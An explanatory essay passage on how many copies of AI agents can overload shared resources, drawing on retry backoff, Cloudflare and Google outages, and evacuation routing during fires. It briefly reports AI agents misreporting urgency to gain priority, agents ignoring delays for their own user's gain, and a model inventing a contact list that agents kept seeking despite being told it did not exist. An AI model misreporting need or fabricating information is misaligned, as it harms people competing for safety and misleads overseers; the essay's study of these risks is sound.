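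If a million requests fail and every app waits exactly 200 seconds to retry, the requests all arrive together again. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends adding a random amount of time, called jitter, to the wait before each retry so that the retries spread out. It also recommends limiting retries, because they can multiply. If a request passes through five layers of software and each layer retries three times, the load on the last layer can grow 243-fold.

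Amazon delays scheduled jobs by a different amount on each machine but keeps each machine's delay the same every time, which makes overloads easier to trace. An evacuation app could similarly calculate each household's delay from its address.

A Cloudflare outage on 12 September 2025 shows how clients that reconnect without random delays can overload a service as it recovers. Cloudflare runs internet infrastructure, and its customers manage their settings through a web dashboard. A bug in a new version of the dashboard made it send far too many requests to a service that checks permissions, which became overloaded at 17:57. When engineers restarted the service, everyone's dashboard tried to log in again at once, and this "thundering herd" (Cloudflare, 2025) made the service unstable again.

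Extra capacity had restored most other functions by 18:17, but the dashboard didn't fully recover until 19:12, after engineers had temporarily limited requests and reversed a faulty repair. Cloudflare planned to add random delays to the dashboard's retries. The delays would not have prevented the outage, because the bug started it, and Cloudflare didn't say in its account how much of the harm came from the bug and how much from the simultaneous logins.

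During a Google Cloud failure in June 2025, Google had a fix, but its systems overloaded the infrastructure they depended on as they restarted. Google said the systems lacked suitable random delays, and the overload took another two hours and 40 minutes to resolve, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

Delays can't fix a lasting shortage of capacity. Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, explains in *What is Backoff For?* that delays help with short spikes but only postpone the work when too many new requests keep arriving. If 12,000 new requests reach the service every second and it can accept 10,000, the backlog grows by 2,000 a second whatever the apps do about retrying. Random departure times in an evacuation have the same limit.

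### How the mechanisms hold up in a crisis

| Mechanism | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Central assignment | A list of agents, the capacity of each option, obedience | One wrong figure misdirects everyone |
| Reservations | A live record, one booking per user, a way to stop users without one | Agents rush the booking system or book places they don't use |
| Rising prices | A live price and a way to pay | Copies all chase the lower price, and poorer users lose out |
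| Private recommendations | A trusted mediator, honest reports, obedience when there is little to gain either way | Users ignore advice that leaves them much worse off |
| Random delays | A separate random draw for each agent, enough time | Impatient agents gain, and a lasting shortage remains |

Fires often cut power and phone service. Random delays still work without a connection, as do assignments or recommendations that arrived beforehand. Reservations and prices stop working because agents can no longer see how much capacity is left. A partial outage may be worse than a complete one, because the booking record might show 2,000 cars on the roads while another 2,000 drive without a booking.

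If every copy falls back on the shortest route when it loses contact, a broken phone mast can send the whole town down the valley road. The app could instead store a random number for each household in advance and use it to choose a road offline.

A wrong capacity estimate does the most damage when nobody can correct it. Suppose a fallen tree has cut the valley road's capacity from 1,000 cars an hour to 500, but the county doesn't know this and sends 2,000 cars to each road. The hill road, which can carry 1,000 cars an hour, clears in two hours, but the valley road takes four. Sending 1,333 cars to the valley road and 2,667 to the hill road would have cleared both in two hours and 40 minutes. Prices or reservations could limit the delay if the operator adjusted them to measured traffic, but an operator relying on the old estimate would oversell the valley road.

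Apps can adjust their random delays without estimating the service's capacity. Suppose a million apps send a total of 5,000 requests a second, but damage has cut the service to 4,000. About a fifth of the requests fail. If each app whose request failed picks its next delay from a range twice as long, the retries arrive at only a few hundred a second, which the service can handle.

Delays are more vulnerable to agents that put their own users first. Amazon calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chances. While everyone else waits, the service can handle another 5,000 requests a second, so an app that ignores its delay gets through at once and saves its user 100 seconds on average. If just over 5,000 apps, half of one percent of the population, do this in the same second, they use up the spare capacity. Copies of one agent that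 ignores delays could easily exceed that number. The even split between two roads gives agents no such incentive. If all 50 drivers disobeyed the mediator, 25 would switch in each direction and the traffic would be the same.

Some users need to go first. The county could hold back 100 of each road's 1,000 hourly places for ambulances and people who need urgent care, though a tenth of the road's capacity would be wasted if nobody used them. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents competing for a shared resource may misreport their priority or need. If claiming urgency works and every copy learns to do it, the county can no longer use those claims to tell who needs to go first. A register of people with medical needs, drawn up before the fire, would be harder to cheat.

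Prices are a bad way to identify urgency. If 4,000 households bid for 2,000 places in the last hour before a fire, most will offer whatever they can afford, and the richer half will leave. A lottery would give each household an equal chance, and assigning places by danger would put those nearest the fire first. Giving every household the same number of credits to bid with would remove the advantage of wealth, but the bids still wouldn't show who was in the most danger.

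### Navigation apps in the Los Angeles fires

Navigation apps already guide large numbers of drivers using shared data. They generally offer each driver a route that looks fast, rather than choosing a good split for the whole city. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using GPS data and recommendations from leading providers. As more drivers followed the recommendations, traffic converged on fewer roads. When everyone followed them, the variety of routes was up to 14% lower than when everyone ignored them.

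The apps reduced carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them. Above a level of use that varied by city and service, this benefit shrank, disappeared or reversed. The study covers only ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show how bad the concentration would be in an evacuation.

In the best-known emergency case, the December 2017 fires around Los Angeles, officials at roadblocks had to turn back cars that navigation apps had sent there, according to Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017). Drivers also posted that apps had steered them towards the flames. The apps failed here because they had bad information. According to the Los Angeles Daily News, the councilman who blamed them for congestion explained that they sent drivers into evacuation areas because their data showed no traffic there. Traffic data alone does not show whether a street is empty because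 people have fled.

The companies tried to keep their maps current. CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017) reported that Waze had marked about 110 closed road segments. Carrier Management (2017) put the number at about 150 and reported that Waze was in contact with the city's transport department but struggled to keep up because the fires were moving so fast. Some news reports said the police had told drivers to avoid the apps altogether. But a police spokesman told CNET Roadshow, which first published the CBS News article, "We're not saying not to use your navigation", and advised caution near the fires.

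These accounts show that apps directed some drivers towards closed or dangerous streets, but none includes a count of the drivers or a measurement of the delays. The claim that apps caused congestion in evacuation areas is plausible, but it comes from the councilman's motion for city departments to report on working with the developers. The Los Angeles case is much better evidence of a shared error than of crowding.

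Faster updates would have reduced that error, but if every app received a closure at once and sent drivers onto the same detour, that road might fill up. The apps would need to keep drivers away from the fire and divide them among several safe routes.

### Who could act

A model's developer can train every copy to wait before retrying, to use a random number when it has one, and to follow an official timetable unless its user is in immediate danger. But the developer doesn't know how much traffic the valley road can carry, or how many copies are in one town.

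A firm that deploys agents may know how many households it serves in that town. It can give each household's agent a separate random number and check that its software doesn't accidentally give them all the same one. It usually won't know what its competitors' agents are about to do.

The operator of a scarce resource knows the most about its capacity and can sometimes enforce a limit, as Cloudflare did when it restricted requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that voluntary restraint won't protect a shared resource, because firms whose agents hold back soon lose out to firms whose agents don't. It suggests that the operator should control access through prices, quotas or rationing. Access is easier to control on a server than on a road, which usually has no gate.

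Public authorities can close roads and decide who should leave first. They could also require companies to accept official closures and departure times in a standard format. A county is probably the only one of these actors that can legitimately decide whether a hospital's patients should leave before a suburb's families. But it would depend on the companies to carry out that decision, so they must share responsibility.

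### Shared models and tests of whole populations

Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the country's industry department, which published it on 10 August 2026. It lists possible safeguards and who could apply them. It explicitly makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't call on the government to limit shared models or require tests of large populations of agents.

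An organisation could check which of its agents share an underlying model, training data or style of instructions, and consider using a wider mix, mainly to stop agents from repeating one another's errors. When agents belong to different organisations, no organisation can see which models the others use unless a shared agreement requires disclosure. Open environments have no such agreement, so nobody can verify how many agents rely on the same model.

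The framework acknowledges that mixing models has limits. In one of its examples, an OpenAI model invented a list of 93 contacts while working with agents that included two of Anthropic's models. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that real diversity requires deliberate design and may make individual agents less consistent or efficient. It advises treating unanimous agreement in an unfamiliar situation as a possible warning sign.

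The framework's proposals for agents that all react to the same signal are a mandatory delay between decision and transaction, and monitoring of the whole population. An operator who saw too many agents acting together could slow or pause them, much as exchanges halt trading. Nobody yet has the authority to do this across separate platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator who stopped all the agents would have legal protection.

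The framework also proposes joint tests, in which organisations that share a system run their agents together in a realistic test environment. Their agreement could make participation compulsory. A firm that doesn't know which agents it will meet can use stand-ins, including more copies of its own agent, but the results are less reliable. Such tests are expensive, because the number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.

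Developers publish little evidence of this kind. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) looked at system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Apart from some basic tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, the only evaluation of several agents together was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Developers may also run unpublished tests.

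A useful test of an evacuation agent would need many copies. Suppose the correlation between their choices of road is 0.01, which is enough to move 50,000 cars in a population of a million. With 20 copies, the number on road A would have a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with 2.2 for independent coin flips, and researchers would need very many runs to notice the difference. With 1,000 copies, the standard deviations would be 52 and 16, and a few dozen different alerts would probably reveal the difference. The test should also include a lost connection and a wrong map, because copies that spread out well under normal conditions may share a fallback that sends them all the same way.

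No organisation governs the household agents on the valley road, and the Australian framework leaves interactions between such personal agents to future work. A county that wanted to know how its residents' agents would behave in a fire would have to arrange the test itself and persuade several competing companies to take part.
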